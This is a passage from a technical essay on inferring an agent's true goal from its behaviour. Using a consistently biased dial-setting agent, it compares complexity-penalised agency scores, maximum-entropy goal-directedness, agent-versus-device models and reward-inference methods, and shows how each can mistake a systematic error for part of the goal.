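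So randomness in one respect gives limited protection. A rival can shorten the description by capturing a regularity in the timing, direction or size of the mistakes, and one such regularity is sufficient if the saving repeats often enough.

A real agent's mistakes can't be patternless over an unlimited number of situations, because a finite mechanism produces them all. Suppose B bits are enough to describe a person's brain, and hence what the person would do in every situation the policy covers. If the true goal adds up the results of separate situations, each situation in which the person errs at least doubles the size of the performance class. With m such situations, specifying the person's place in the class takes at least m bits, but describing the brain takes at most B, however large m is. The excess regularity is therefore at least m − B, up to a constant. Since m includes situations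 that never arise, it could be far larger than B.

A reader of an early summary of PreDCA raised a version of this worry. With a uniform policy prior, the measure might imply that a person's only goal is to act exactly as their brain makes them act. A system that adopted this goal would imitate the person, mistakes included. The usual reply is to give simple policies more weight in the prior.

### Parts of the goal that behaviour doesn't reveal

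The complexity penalty can favour the wrong goal even when an agent has no excess regularity. Suppose the dial agent also wants the lamp in the next room to stay off, but nothing it does at the dial affects the lamp. A utility function that includes the lamp and one that omits it rank the agent's policies in the same way, so their performance classes are identical. If the clause about the lamp takes 12 bits, the penalty favours the goal without the lamp by 12 bits, or about 4,000 to 1. The margin would be the same if the agent set the dial perfectly every day.

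The lamp belongs to the unrevealed part of the goal. Vereshchagin and Shen give a similar abstract example, in which they model a random string as a member of the set of all strings of its length, then remove another random string from the set. The first string is as typical of the new set as of the old one, but the new set takes many more bits to describe because the description has to specify the missing string. Similarly, including a detailed aversion to something the agent never does makes a goal longer to describe without changing how well it fits the agent's behaviour.

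They also prove that if 2^k different sets of about the same complexity and size all contain the data, there is another set of about that size whose description is roughly k bits shorter. So if the behaviour doesn't distinguish between a great many equally detailed goals, some less detailed goal fits it about as well and gets a higher score. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone would recognize this simpler goal as a sensible one.

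The reader's objection about happiness is a case of this problem. Suppose the true goal is happiness as understood by much wiser people, and the rival goal is the chemical state of the brain. An ordinary person's policy serves both about equally well. Suppose also that the true goal takes only 40 more bits to describe, or about five typed characters. Because the performance classes are the same size, the complexity penalty favours the chemical goal by 40 bits, or about a trillion to one.

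The richer goal wins only if it fits the person's behaviour better by more than 40 bits. Suppose the person would turn down a number of offers to be kept in a vat and dosed with drugs. Refusing is right under the richer goal but a mistake under the chemical goal. If the offers are independent of everything else in the policy, each refusal at least doubles the chemical goal's performance class relative to the richer one's. More than 40 refusals would therefore put the richer goal ahead. The offers can be hypothetical, since the policy covers those too.

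These refusals also fit a patched version of the crude goal, such as "the chemical state, but never by way of a vat". If the patch takes 20 bits, the patched goal explains every refusal as well as the richer goal does and is 20 bits shorter. The score then favours the patched goal, which rules out vats but omits the person's reason for objecting to them and gives no guidance about a new technology that the patch doesn't mention.

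More data of this kind would help only with preferences that already affect what the person would do. What someone would value after becoming much wiser may depend on arguments they have never heard and wouldn't now follow. If no choice in their present policy depends on those values, the policy doesn't contain them, and watching the person for longer cannot uncover them. A defender of the measure could reply that a policy covers situations in which the person hears the arguments and has time to think. Those situations would reveal some of the missing detail, but only as much as a human could understand and act on, and only if the policy counts those later responses as the person's own.

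### Conditions for and against the true goal

With a uniform policy prior, the true goal has the highest total, or comes close to it, under these conditions:

- The agent does so well by its true goal that few policies match it.
- Its mistakes follow no short rule in timing, direction or size, beyond what is typical of policies that do equally well.
- Any regular mistake affects too few of the situations in the policy to repay the bits that describe it.
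- Each detail of the goal affects what the agent would do somewhere in its policy, by enough to repay the bits for that detail.

A rival is likely to win under these:

- The same mistake recurs in a large number of situations, including ones that never arise.
- The mistakes vary in one respect, such as direction, but are regular in another, such as size.
- The mistakes look patternless, but a short program generates them.
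- Part of the goal concerns things that the agent cannot affect or has not understood.
- A cruder goal, perhaps with a patch or two, recommends nearly the same behaviour.

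## Does giving more weight to simple policies remove the problem?

A uniform prior over policies gives a policy that follows a short rule the same probability as one with no pattern. That is why the dial agent's regular mistake looked like such an achievement. The obvious remedy is a prior that gives short programs more weight, and Kosoy and Appel themselves suggest one.

### The exact copy of a brain

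The reader who worried that a uniform prior would favour the goal of acting exactly as one's brain does attached a condition: the policy must contain more actions than the number of bits needed to specify the brain. A second reader, who proposed the simplicity-weighted prior as a solution, doubted that this condition was necessary. If N actions are available at each step, prescribing one more action makes the performance class N times less probable and adds one symbol to the description. The second reader counted that symbol as one bit, so for any N above 2 the goal's total score would rise without limit as more actions were prescribed.

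The arithmetic is wrong, because a symbol that picks out one of N actions carries log2 N bits. With 16 actions, each further prescribed action adds 4 bits of competence and 4 bits of length, so the total doesn't change, as with Alice's list. Exact copying gains only if the behaviour has a shorter description than the list of actions, so the first reader's condition matters. If a policy covers n situations and the brain takes B bits to describe, the exact copy's total is n × log2 N − B, less a small overhead. With two actions to choose from, exact copying gains once n exceeds B, as the first reader said. With more actions, it gains at a smaller n.

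Suppose a 600-bit program generates an agent's behaviour in 1,000 situations with 16 possible actions each. Under a uniform prior over policies, the agent has 4,000 bits of competence by the exact-copy utility, which leaves 3,400 after subtracting the utility's length of 600 bits. Now suppose the prior instead generates programs by coin tosses, so that a policy with an L-bit program has a probability of at least 2^(−L). The agent's own policy then has a probability of at least 2^(−600), so its competence by any utility function is at most 600 bits. The exact-copy utility has to contain the policy, so it is also about 600 bits long. Subtracting that length leaves roughly zero, and adding more situations doesn't raise the total.

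The remedy does stop the exact copy from gaining an unlimited advantage, but it doesn't guarantee that a simpler and more sensible utility function will win. A policy can do very well by such a function and still have a short program, which gives it substantial weight. The second reader expected the simpler function to keep almost all the competence, on the assumption that any policy that does better by it than the agent would be too complex to have much weight.

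### The ceiling

Kosoy ran into this difficulty in an informal note on whether behaviour alone can show that an agent has goals. She considered requiring the policy to be much harder to describe than the goal U. But "the best policy for U" already describes a policy, and it is hardly longer than the description of U. The same observation, applied to the total score, gives a limit that we can derive in four steps.

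1. A policy with an L-bit program has a prior probability of at least 2^(−L).
2. Suppose a program can work out the best policy from U and a known environment. It consists of the shortest program for U plus a routine that tries every policy and keeps the best, so its length is K(U) + c. The constant c covers the search routine and whatever it takes to describe the environment.
3. The best policy does at least as well by U as the agent does, so it belongs to the performance class. The class therefore has a probability of at least 2^(−K(U) − c).
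4. Competence is then at most K(U) + c, and the total g(U) − K(U) is at most c.

Description length doesn't depend on running time, so the search routine isn't penalized for being slow. For 100 days at the dial, it would go through 16^100 lists, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Therefore, no goal can have a total above c, however well the agent serves it. The utility function that values everything equally and the exact copy both have totals just below zero, so the inferred goal's total must lie in the narrow range between theirs and c. A long goal that the agent serves badly can still have a total far below that range.

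In an ordinary programming language, c might be a few hundred bits, which would allow enormous odds. But c depends on the language, and it may shrink to a few bits if we supply the environment as an input and choose a language with a built-in instruction for "best policy for". No goal can then beat the exact copy by more than those few bits plus the copy's overhead.

### Back to the dial

When the dial agent reads the best position from a display, a uniform prior puts the shifted utility about 38 bits ahead on the first morning. If short programs are weighted more heavily, the shortest policy that does as well as the agent is "copy the reading" when scored by the true goal, and "copy the reading, plus one" when scored by the shifted utility. If "plus one" takes 10 bits, the shifted utility gains 10 bits of competence but also takes 10 more bits to describe, because its description must include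 the same clause. The two candidates therefore tie, even after ten thousand mornings.

Giving more weight to simple policies removes the runaway lead, but it also removes any reason to prefer the true goal. A programming language may also make "plus one" slightly shorter to write in a policy than in a goal, or the reverse. The table gives competence minus description length for three invented languages. We treat the shortest program in each performance class as having all of that class's weight.

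| Bits for "plus one" | True goal | Shifted utility | Everything equally good | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in a policy, 10 in a goal | 12 − 15 = −3 | 22 − 25 = −3 | 0 − 2 = −2 | Everything equally good |
| 8 in a policy, 12 in a goal | 12 − 9 = 3 | 20 − 21 = −1 | 0 − 2 = −2 | True goal |
| 12 in a policy, 8 in a goal | 12 − 9 = 3 | 24 − 17 = 7 | 0 − 2 = −2 | Shifted utility |

The agent behaves identically in all three rows. Changing the language moves each total by a few bits, which is enough to change the winner.

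Changing the programming language shifts description length only by a constant, which is normally harmless. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* contrasts this with an older measure of intelligence by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which averages an agent's performance over all computable environments and can change with the language by an amount that has no useful limit. But the ceiling here is also a constant of the same kind, so limiting the shift to a constant guarantees very little.

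In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy writes that there is no canonical way to ascribe a utility function to a rock. She expects the inferred utility function to be stable only for systems with a very high agency score. But if a program can compute the best policy, no system has a very high score, so there is no canonical way to ascribe a utility function to a skilled person either.

### Environments that no program can compute

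Kosoy and Appel nevertheless expect that agents of arbitrarily high finite competence exist, once someone extends their theory to an unlimited span of time. This is consistent with the ceiling because the second step above assumed that a program can find the best policy, and their prior over environments need not allow that.

The standard example is the Solomonoff prior, which mixes all computable environments and gives more weight to those with short programs. The mixture itself isn't computable, because no general method can tell which programs will eventually produce an output. If no program computes a perfect policy for U under such a prior, better programs still come closer to one, and fewer and fewer policies match them. The probability of the performance class therefore falls towards zero, and competence rises without limit.

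Kosoy first argued in an informal note that a sensible definition must take computing time into account. She later corrected the note, adding that an uncomputable prior also makes the definition work. The successor measure in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* relies on this, and replaces the probability of the performance class with the description length of the simplest policy in that class.

For a biased agent, though, an uncomputable prior can make the problem worse. Suppose the agent is perfect by the shifted utility and no program matches it, so its competence by that utility is infinite. By the true goal, the agent falls short of the best possible result by some definite amount. Programs can come as close to that result as we like, so some program of finite length does at least as well as the agent, and the agent's competence by the true goal is finite. No finite description penalty can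 offset the infinite difference in competence that favors the shifted utility.

This also limits what a uniqueness theorem could do. Kosoy conjectured that if one policy is perfect for two utility functions, the two are equivalent in a certain local sense. A reader pointed out that one can alter a utility function in situations the agent never brings about, and she agreed that the conjecture as stated is false. If someone repaired it, the theorem would guarantee that we find the shifted utility for an agent that is perfect apart from a consistent bias, because its policy maximizes that utility.

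Real agents are far from perfect, and the ceiling is likely to return for them. In the discussion under *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a reader considered programs that approximate the best policy by explicit search. Such a program needs a description of the goal, a general search routine and a number that sets how long to search. That number can be huge and still have a short description, for instance as a value of the Ackermann function, which grows faster than any tower of exponents of fixed height. So a policy that pursues its goal extremely well may have a very short program, and therefore a low score. The reader offered this as a heuristic argument, not a proof.

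A program of this kind that pursues a person's true goal would almost certainly do at least as well as the person. Its length is the goal's length plus a modest constant, so the person's total by the true goal is again at most a modest constant. Kosoy called the reader's point important and said it is why she expects the measure without computing limits to be only a toy model.

### Charging for computing time

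A more realistic version has to penalize slow programs, and Kosoy sketches one in an informal note. A program first builds a circuit, which then carries out the policy step by step. The penalty on a policy has five parts: the length of the program, the time and memory the program needs to build the circuit, and the time and memory the circuit uses at each step. The total is a weighted sum of these parts, using the logarithms of the times, and each weight is adjustable.

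The penalty uses the logarithm of the running time because searching through all strings of n bits takes about 2^n steps. If each doubling of the running time adds one bit to the penalty, the search adds about as much as writing the n bits into the program. Trying every list for 100 days at the dial would then add about 400 bits, the same as writing out one list. "Find the best policy for U" therefore no longer provides a low-complexity policy in every performance class, so the ceiling no longer applies.

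In a forum discussion of the same issue, one commenter imagined a 100-byte program that recognizes checkmate, 50,000 bytes of code that trains a chess-playing network, and a finished network of a billion bytes. If the complexity measure ignores computing time, the trained player is no more complex than the 50,000 bytes of training code, because running that code produces it. A program that searches the game exhaustively would be shorter still. If the measure gives heavy weight to training time and thinking time, a strong player can be far more complex than the description of checkmate, and attributing the goal "win at chess" to it earns a large positive score.

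The exact copy gains nothing from the change. Its complexity includes the complexity of computing the policy it copies, so it still scores near zero, as Kosoy told a reader who raised the point. Time limits don't change the result in the dial example either. Copying a reading and adding one to it are both fast, so the true goal and the shifted utility remain tied.

### A precise expert with a steady bias

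On harder tasks, the tie can become a large lead for the wrong goal. For example, a valuer tries to predict what houses will sell for. She weighs the street, the roof, the local schools and recent sales, and reaches a figure within about 1 percent of the sale price. Then she always adds 5 percent. We stipulate that her true goal is accuracy and the extra 5 percent is a mistake.

Suppose her policy has a complexity of 200 bits, including the penalty for computing time. She does excellently by the shifted utility, "5 percent above the selling price", and suppose no policy of lower complexity does as well. Her competence by that utility is then about 200 bits. Her errors by the true goal average about 5 percent. A crude formula based on floor area and postcode may do equally well by the true goal if its errors also average 5 percent, even though they are scattered in both directions. If this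 formula has a complexity of 150 bits, her competence by the true goal is at most about 150 bits, because the formula belongs to that goal's performance class.

The shifted utility leads by 50 bits in competence. If the shift adds 10 bits to the description, its lead in the total score is 40 bits, or odds of about a trillion to one. The numbers are made up, but the conclusion requires only that a crude policy take at least 10 fewer bits to describe than a version of the valuer without the bias.

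Without its last step, the valuer's policy is about 190 bits long and nearly perfect by the true goal. If no shorter policy were as accurate as the biased valuer, her competence by the true goal would be 190 bits and the two goals would tie, as they do for the dial. But the crude formula matches her accuracy with only 150 bits, which produces the 40-bit lead. The lead tends to grow with skill, because greater precision takes a longer policy. A valuer who was within 0.1 percent before adding her 5 percent would have a longer policy, but the crude formula would still match her by the true goal.

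When a bias is a separate step that comes after the skilled part of the work, the weighted prior never favours the true goal by more than a few bits. The shift adds about as many bits to the policy as to the goal, so the two additions cancel. That leaves the gap between precise and rough policies, which can only favour the shifted utility.

The prior does work as its supporters hoped when a bias saves effort, because a shortcut makes a policy simpler. Suppose another valuer never inspects the roof and so overvalues old houses. Her policy takes 150 bits to describe, and no shorter policy is as accurate. Her own policy is in every performance class, so no utility function can give her more than about 150 bits of competence, and the true goal already gives her that much. A rival goal that includes the overvaluation can't gain any competence, so it loses by the full length of its extra clause.

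How much this helps with people depends on which of their biases are shortcuts. Present bias may or may not be one. Doing two fewer tasks than planned seems to add a step to the plan, which would make the biased policy more complex. But keeping to a plan may need memory and self-control that giving in does not, in which case the biased policy would be simpler. To tell which is right, we would need to know something about how people make these choices, as well as what they chose.

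The result also depends on how much weight we give computing time. Suppose computing time accounts for 80 of the first valuer's 200 bits and 40 of the crude formula's 150. If we halve its weight, the two policies come to 160 and 130 bits, and the shifted utility's lead falls from 40 bits to 20. If we give it no weight and find no shorter programs, they come to 120 and 110 bits, and the lead disappears, even though the behaviour is the same in each case.

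Kosoy leaves the size of the penalties open, and she doesn't think a simple time limit is the final answer. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* mentions Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, which limits computing resources. Limits like this usually give agents that a computer could run in principle but that would still take far too long. She is looking for a "frugal" prior, one rich enough to describe the world and still practical to reason with. No such prior yet determines how heavily to penalize computing time.

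### The telos margin

*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* arrives at a similar measure but starts from the saying that people do not maximize utility and merely carry out the habits that evolution gave them. The post argues that some utility function fits any behaviour, so the question is which description is shorter. It defines an agent's telos as the complexity of its behaviour minus the complexity of the simplest utility function that this behaviour maximizes.

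A pocket calculator has almost no telos, since the goal "give the right answer to this sum" is as complex as the calculator's behaviour. An AI system that maximizes paperclip production has an enormous amount of telos, according to the post, because its goal is very simple but it responds to every obstacle in elaborate ways. People are somewhere in between.

The utility function that always gives 0 would spoil this definition, as it spoils any search for the shortest goal. The post therefore adds a second penalty, the number of bits needed to pick out the agent's behaviour from all the behaviours that maximize U. For the always-0 function, this number is nearly the full complexity of the behaviour, so the function loses its advantage.

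With this correction, the telos margin turns out to be almost the same thing as Kosoy's total score with a simplicity-weighted prior. We can check this from the definitions. Let A be a policy that maximizes U, and let C be the constant the post allows for converting a behaviour into a utility function. Then

margin = K(A) + C − K(U) − (bits to pick out A)

When A is optimal for U, the performance class consists of all the optimal policies, and its probability is 2^(−g(U)). The probability of A itself is about 2^(−K(A)). Picking A out of the class therefore takes about K(A) − g(U) bits, and substituting this gives

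margin = g(U) − K(U) + C

The complexity of the behaviour cancels out, and the ceiling applies here too. If a program can work out how to maximize paperclips from a description of paperclips and a known environment, the paperclip maximizer's behaviour is only slightly more complex than its goal, however elaborate it looks. The post uses an uncomputable prior for the environment, so there may be exceptions. But the enormous gap it describes is easier to justify if the complexity measure also penalizes computing time.

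A reader of the post objected that some agents have no utility function. An agent that always moves from state A to B, from B to C and from C back to A seems to prefer each state to the one before, which no ranking of the three states allows. The author replied that a utility function may depend on the whole history of what the agent observed and did, so it can reward going around the cycle. That function is again the exact-copy utility, whose margin is close to zero.

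For a biased agent, the telos margin is stricter than Kosoy's score, because a utility function qualifies only if the agent's behaviour is optimal for it. An agent that sets the dial one step too high every day does not maximize its true goal, so the true goal does not qualify. The shifted utility, the always-0 function and the exact copy all do.

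## Do measures that treat errors as noise handle a biased agent better?

Kosoy's score doesn't model how an agent falls short of its goal. Two other measures do. Each predicts behaviour from a goal plus random error, then checks how well the prediction fits, but the dial agent's error isn't random.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when this helps us predict it. To turn a utility function into a prediction, they use a soft optimizer, which chooses better actions more often than worse ones but doesn't always choose the best. In a single decision, it chooses action d with a probability proportional to

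e^(r · U(d))

Here r is the rationality parameter, usually written β, but we already use β for present bias. At r = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as r grows the probability of the best action approaches 1. The soft optimizer is the most random policy that reaches a given average utility, so it makes as few other assumptions about the agent as possible.

Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, is the advantage of the best-fitting soft optimizer over blind guessing:

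MEG(U) = max over r of the agent's average of Σ [ log P_r(action) − log(1 / number of actions) ]

The sum runs over the agent's decisions. In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse, and the mouse moves towards it 80 percent of the time. The best-fitting soft optimizer also moves towards the cheese 80 percent of the time, and MEG is 0.28 bits. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese has a MEG of 1 bit. A mouse that moves away from the cheese 80 percent of the time has a MEG of 0.28 bits, the same as the first mouse, because r can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a policy a negative score instead.

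We can now calculate MEG for the dial. Under the true goal, the best-fitting soft optimizer chooses the best position with probability 0.414 and the agent's setting, one step above it, with probability 0.172. Predicting the agent's setting therefore takes −log2 0.172 = 2.54 bits a day. A blind guess takes 4 bits, so MEG under the true goal is 1.46 bits a day. Under the shifted utility, r can be infinite, so the soft optimizer always makes the agent's choice. MEG is then the full 4 bits a day, 2.54 more than under the true goal.

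Counting policies gave the same long-run rate, for this reason:

1. The probability that a soft optimizer produces a given list of settings depends only on the list's total error. Every list with the same total error as the agent's has the same probability, 0.172^n after n days, and every better list has a higher one.
2. These probabilities can't add up to more than 1. So at most 1/0.172^n lists, or about 5.8^n, do at least as well as the agent.
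3. At the best-fitting r, the soft optimizer's average error equals the agent's, which is one step a day. Its own lists therefore have a total error of n or less about half the time, and seldom much less than n. The number of such lists can't be far below the limit in step 2.

If the dial were an infinite straight line, the probability would be exactly 1/(3 + 2√2), where 3 + 2√2 is the growth factor of the central Delannoy numbers. After five days, the count is about 2 bits below the limit, and this gap grows very slowly. With a 10-bit penalty for the shift, the shifted utility therefore overtakes the true goal on day 4 instead of day 5.

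The soft optimizer works well when an agent's errors are random and follow the soft optimizer's own distribution. The true goal then predicts the agent's settings better than the shifted utility does, by about 0.45 bits a day, even without the complexity penalty.

### Restricting what the goal can be about

MEG has no complexity penalty. When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest MEG among the utility functions in some class. To exclude the exact copy, they restrict the variables a utility function may depend on, for instance to the states an agent reaches and not the actions it takes. They mention a penalty for complex utility functions as an alternative.

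On the dial, this restriction protects the true goal only if it hides the mistake. If a utility function may depend on both the setting and the best position, the shifted utility wins on the first day, 4 bits to 1.46. If it may depend only on the distance between the two, the winner is "exactly one step away, on either side", with 3 bits a day. If it may depend only on whether the agent hits the best position, "hit" and "miss" both score 0.09 bits a day, because the agent always misses and MEG ignores the sign. Only someone who already knew what the agent cared about could choose a restriction that hid the direction and size of the error.

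MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. An agent has to cross from the top left to the top right without stepping onto a cliff that runs along the top row, while wind sometimes blows it upwards. It gets 10 points on the goal square, loses 10 on a cliff square and loses 1 anywhere else. They report MEG in natural-log units, each equal to 1.44 bits.

In the first experiment, the policies were optimal apart from a fixed rate of random actions. As this rate rose from 0.1 to 0.9, MEG measured against the environment's own reward fell from 2.4 to 0.008, and MEG measured against the best utility function a small neural network could find fell from 26.1 to 0.09. Both should fall as errors increase, but at the lowest error rate the network's utility function scored more than ten times as high as the reward the policy was built to pursue. A likely explanation is that a soft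 optimizer seldom makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward, whereas these policies were as likely to step off the cliff as to make a harmless mistake. Even random errors can therefore count against the true goal if they are distributed differently from a soft optimizer's errors.

The second experiment used optimal policies and widened the goal from one square to as many as four along the top row and back column. With the widest goal, MEG was 18.9 by the actual reward and 35.4 by the best utility function the network found. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal limited to those squares predicted it better. The difference is about 24 bits, and a complexity penalty would have to exceed that for the actual reward to score higher. Although these policies made no mistakes, their regular way of achieving the goal was enough to make a narrower goal fit better than the actual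 one.

### An agent that errs at a fixed rate

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) ask in *Agents and Devices* whether a system is easier to describe as an agent with a goal or as a device that turns inputs directly into outputs. They give the two descriptions even prior odds and update them by Bayes' rule. A thermostat is a borderline case because the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" and the rule "if it is too cold, heat" are about equally simple.

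Their agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks evenly among the rest. The observer doesn't know ε and averages over all its values from 0 to 1. Suppose there are N actions, only one of them best each time, and the agent errs in k of n decisions. Its behaviour then has the probability

(1 / (N − 1))^k · 1 / ( (n + 1) · C(n, k) )

The dial agent errs every day when judged by its true goal, so the probability of its choices over n days is 1/15^n · 1/(n + 1). It never errs when judged by the shifted utility, so the probability is 1/(n + 1). The shifted utility's lead therefore grows by log2 15, or 3.91 bits, a day. After three days the lead is 11.7 bits, which is enough to offset a 10-bit description.

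This model gives the true goal almost no credit because it treats a miss of one step the same as a miss of eight. For the first 64 days, the true goal predicts the agent worse than a blind guess. After that it does slightly better, but only because the model has learned that the agent avoids the best position.

| Method | Long-run lead of the shifted utility, in bits a day | Overtakes the true goal if the shift costs 10 bits | If it costs 20 bits |
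|---|---|---|---|
| Counting policies | 2.54 | Day 5 | Day 9 |
| Soft optimizer, with a complexity penalty added | 2.54 | Day 4 | Day 8 |
| Fixed error rate, with a complexity penalty | 3.91 | Day 3 | Day 6 |

The choice of noise model therefore affects how quickly the shifted utility comes to score as well as the true one, but a regular error still takes fewer bits to encode in the goal than as noise.

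Orseau and colleagues do penalize complex goals in the general version of their measure, which gives each utility function a weight of 2^(−length), as Kosoy's score does. They also consider a version that penalizes devices for computing time but doesn't penalize agents for planning. Because this might make everything look like an agent, they suggest doubling the penalty on goals. On the dial, this would turn a 10-bit shift into a 20-bit one and postpone the reversal from day 3 to day 6.

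Their experiments used a much simpler list of goals. A triangle moved around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons, and the only candidate goals were the four balloons, weighted equally. The rival devices chose each move based on what was directly in front of the triangle and on its last move.

When the triangle flew straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description was more probable. When it ran in circles, or turned whenever it met a wall, the device description was more probable, even though one might say that the triangle "wants to avoid walls". When the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough, the agent description was still more probable, by odds of about 100,000 to 1.

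The detour shows that a noise model can tolerate a good deal of error. But none of the candidates had the detour built in, so the experiment couldn't reveal the kind of misreading that the dial produces. Describing the trajectory using the blue balloon took about 104 bits, so a goal that made every step of the detour the single best move could have taken more than 90 extra bits to describe and still have been chosen. If the detour followed no rule, the balloon would still be chosen, because listing the 66 moves takes 132 bits.

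The device description wouldn't keep the dial agent's true goal from being misread either. "Copy the reading, plus one" is a short rule that predicts every setting, so it eventually scores better than the true goal, just as the shifted utility does.

In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. When the agent model assumed a single goal plus noise, the agent description took 92 natural-log units and the device description took 64, so the triangle looked more like a device. Orseau and colleagues then allowed the agent to switch goals with a small penalty per switch, and the agent description fell to 30 units. The original model had treated the change of goal as a long run of errors. With goal switches represented separately from errors, the model could recover both goals.

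### More demonstrations, or less trust in them

Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour often assume the agent is a soft optimizer, or Boltzmann-rational. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a theorem by Skalse and Abate that, even with unlimited data, this assumption leads to the right optimal policies only if the agent takes optimal actions more often than any others. The dial agent never takes an optimal action, so it doesn't meet this condition.

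*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers experts whose behaviour fits a reward close to the true one, and concludes that "No amount of demonstrations removes this bias." An expert who is only more or less random than the model expects is easier to handle, because their behaviour fits the true reward multiplied by a constant, which ranks outcomes in the same order.

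Another approach, from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is to trust the observations less. In RLHF, developers train a reward model on people's comparisons of a system's outputs. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that the usual model attributes departures from the reward to uniform random noise rather than systematic bias. It proposes adjusting the rationality parameter so that less reliable comparisons count for less.

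On the dial, we can do this by fixing r for both candidates in advance. The shifted utility then gains 1.44r bits a day on its rival. At r = 0.1 this is only 0.144 bits, so a 10-bit penalty outweighs the accumulated lead until day 70. Lowering r further postpones the reversal, but only r = 0 prevents it, and then the behaviour provides no evidence about the goal and the simplest goal wins. The method is more promising when a bias affects only some choices, since the others can keep their full weight, but we have to know which choices are suspect.

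The soft optimizer's errors also come only from how it chooses. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational learner would have to estimate the value of every action perfectly. It would then choose somewhat at random. A biased agent can go wrong earlier, when it estimates values, and in the same direction every time, like a shopkeeper whose scales read 2 percent heavy.

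### Measures from 2025 and 2026

The agency measure in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026), a preprint from March, has no noise model. It scores how agentic a system is by comparing the system's reward function with that of an ideal agent, which seeks out situations it predicts badly and tries to keep many options under its control. Before comparing the two rewards, the method removes differences that don't affect which behaviour is best. It starts from the reward for which the system's behaviour is optimal, so it counts the dial agent's mistake as a goal before the comparison begins.

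The same kind of distance can show how far apart the dial's two goals are. If we subtract each utility function's average, scale both to length 1 and take the ordinary distance between them, we get 0.43, where 0 means the goals are equivalent and 2 means they are opposite. The shifted utility is therefore fairly close to the true goal. But we need to know the true goal to calculate this distance, so it can't help us find that goal.

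One difficulty that Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* is how any measure could tell neighbouring goals apart, such as a goal and the same goal with one more condition attached. They conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. The dial suggests a different problem, because the measures can tell "the best position" from "one above the best position" after a few days but rank the wrong one higher.

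Rajcic and Søgaard also object that MEG doesn't separate having a goal from being able to reach it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by comparing an agent with what it could achieve if it made full use of its abilities:

goal-directedness = (agent's result − random result) / (best result within its abilities − random result)

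In March and April 2025 they tested eight language models on tasks with toy blocks. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower using noisy measurements of each block. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate a block's height, and they recorded its errors. They used these errors to simulate how tall a tower the model should manage, so a model that measures badly can still get a full score.

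The dial agent is one step off, and a random setting is four steps off on average. If the agent could have set the dial perfectly, its goal-directedness, measured against the true goal, is 3/4. If it also adds the extra step in a separate test of its abilities, the best it can do is one step off, so its score is 1 and the consistent bias no longer counts against the true goal. But the shifted utility also scores 1, so the measure can't distinguish the two. Everitt and colleagues avoid this problem because they give the model its goal in the prompt.

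Most of the models performed worse than their abilities allowed, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only one part of a larger task. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a lack of goal-directedness. If the score depended on inferring the goal from behaviour, the inferred goal might instead be "a tall tower with little measuring".

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) found errors with a clear direction. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, navigate small mazes, some of which contained a key that opened nothing. In the mazes with a key, about 97 percent of the model's moves were optimal, but 75 percent of the suboptimal moves went towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress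 in games.

A noise model that spreads errors evenly misses this pattern, while a goal that gives the key a little value would capture it. Because the errors are rare, capturing the pattern shortens the description only slightly. If half of the non-optimal moves would go towards the key by chance, the saving is about 0.19 bits per error, and it takes roughly 1,900 moves to offset the length of a 10-bit clause about keys.

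Arghal and colleagues also looked for the source of the errors inside the model. In mazes without keys, they trained a small classifier on the model's internal activity to reconstruct where the model represented the walls, the goal and itself. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the reconstructed map. Many of the mistakes may therefore come from an inaccurate internal map rather than a different goal or random choice. The evidence is weak because the classifier got only about 70 percent of the squares right, and the team couldn't reliably change the model's moves by editing the activity the classifier had read.

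## Would it help to describe the bias separately from the goal?

A noise model can represent random errors but not a rule such as "one step too high", so the rule is misread as part of the goal. A richer description of the agent could represent the rule separately. Armstrong and Mindermann build one by splitting a policy into a reward function and a planner. The reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number, and we can treat it here as a utility function. The planner, p, maps reward functions to policies. It represents the agent's rationality and biases, and p(R) is what the agent does if it wants R.

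For the dial agent, the planner should be "find the setting with the highest reward, then go one step higher", and the reward function should be the true goal. We call this the intended pair. For a person, the intended pair is the one that agrees with human judgements about which habits are biases and which are preferences.

Armstrong and Mindermann make the task as easy as possible for the observer, who already knows the whole policy and how the environment works and so has nothing left to learn by watching. A pair (p, R) is compatible if p(R) equals the policy, and the observer only has to choose among the compatible pairs.

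### Every goal fits every policy

Their first theorem is that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner may ignore its input. The dial agent might want nothing except rain on Tuesdays and have a planner that sets the dial one step too high whatever the agent wants. Requiring the planner and reward function to produce the agent's policy therefore doesn't rule out any candidate for R.

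This is a "no free lunch" result, meaning that no method can succeed in every case without assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem about corrupted reward signals to show how badly a helper could do. Regret is the difference between the best achievable total reward and the total that a policy achieves. For any policy the helper follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest possible across all policies and reward functions. The helper can't rule out that reward function, since every reward function is compatible with what it knows.

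### The shortest pairs

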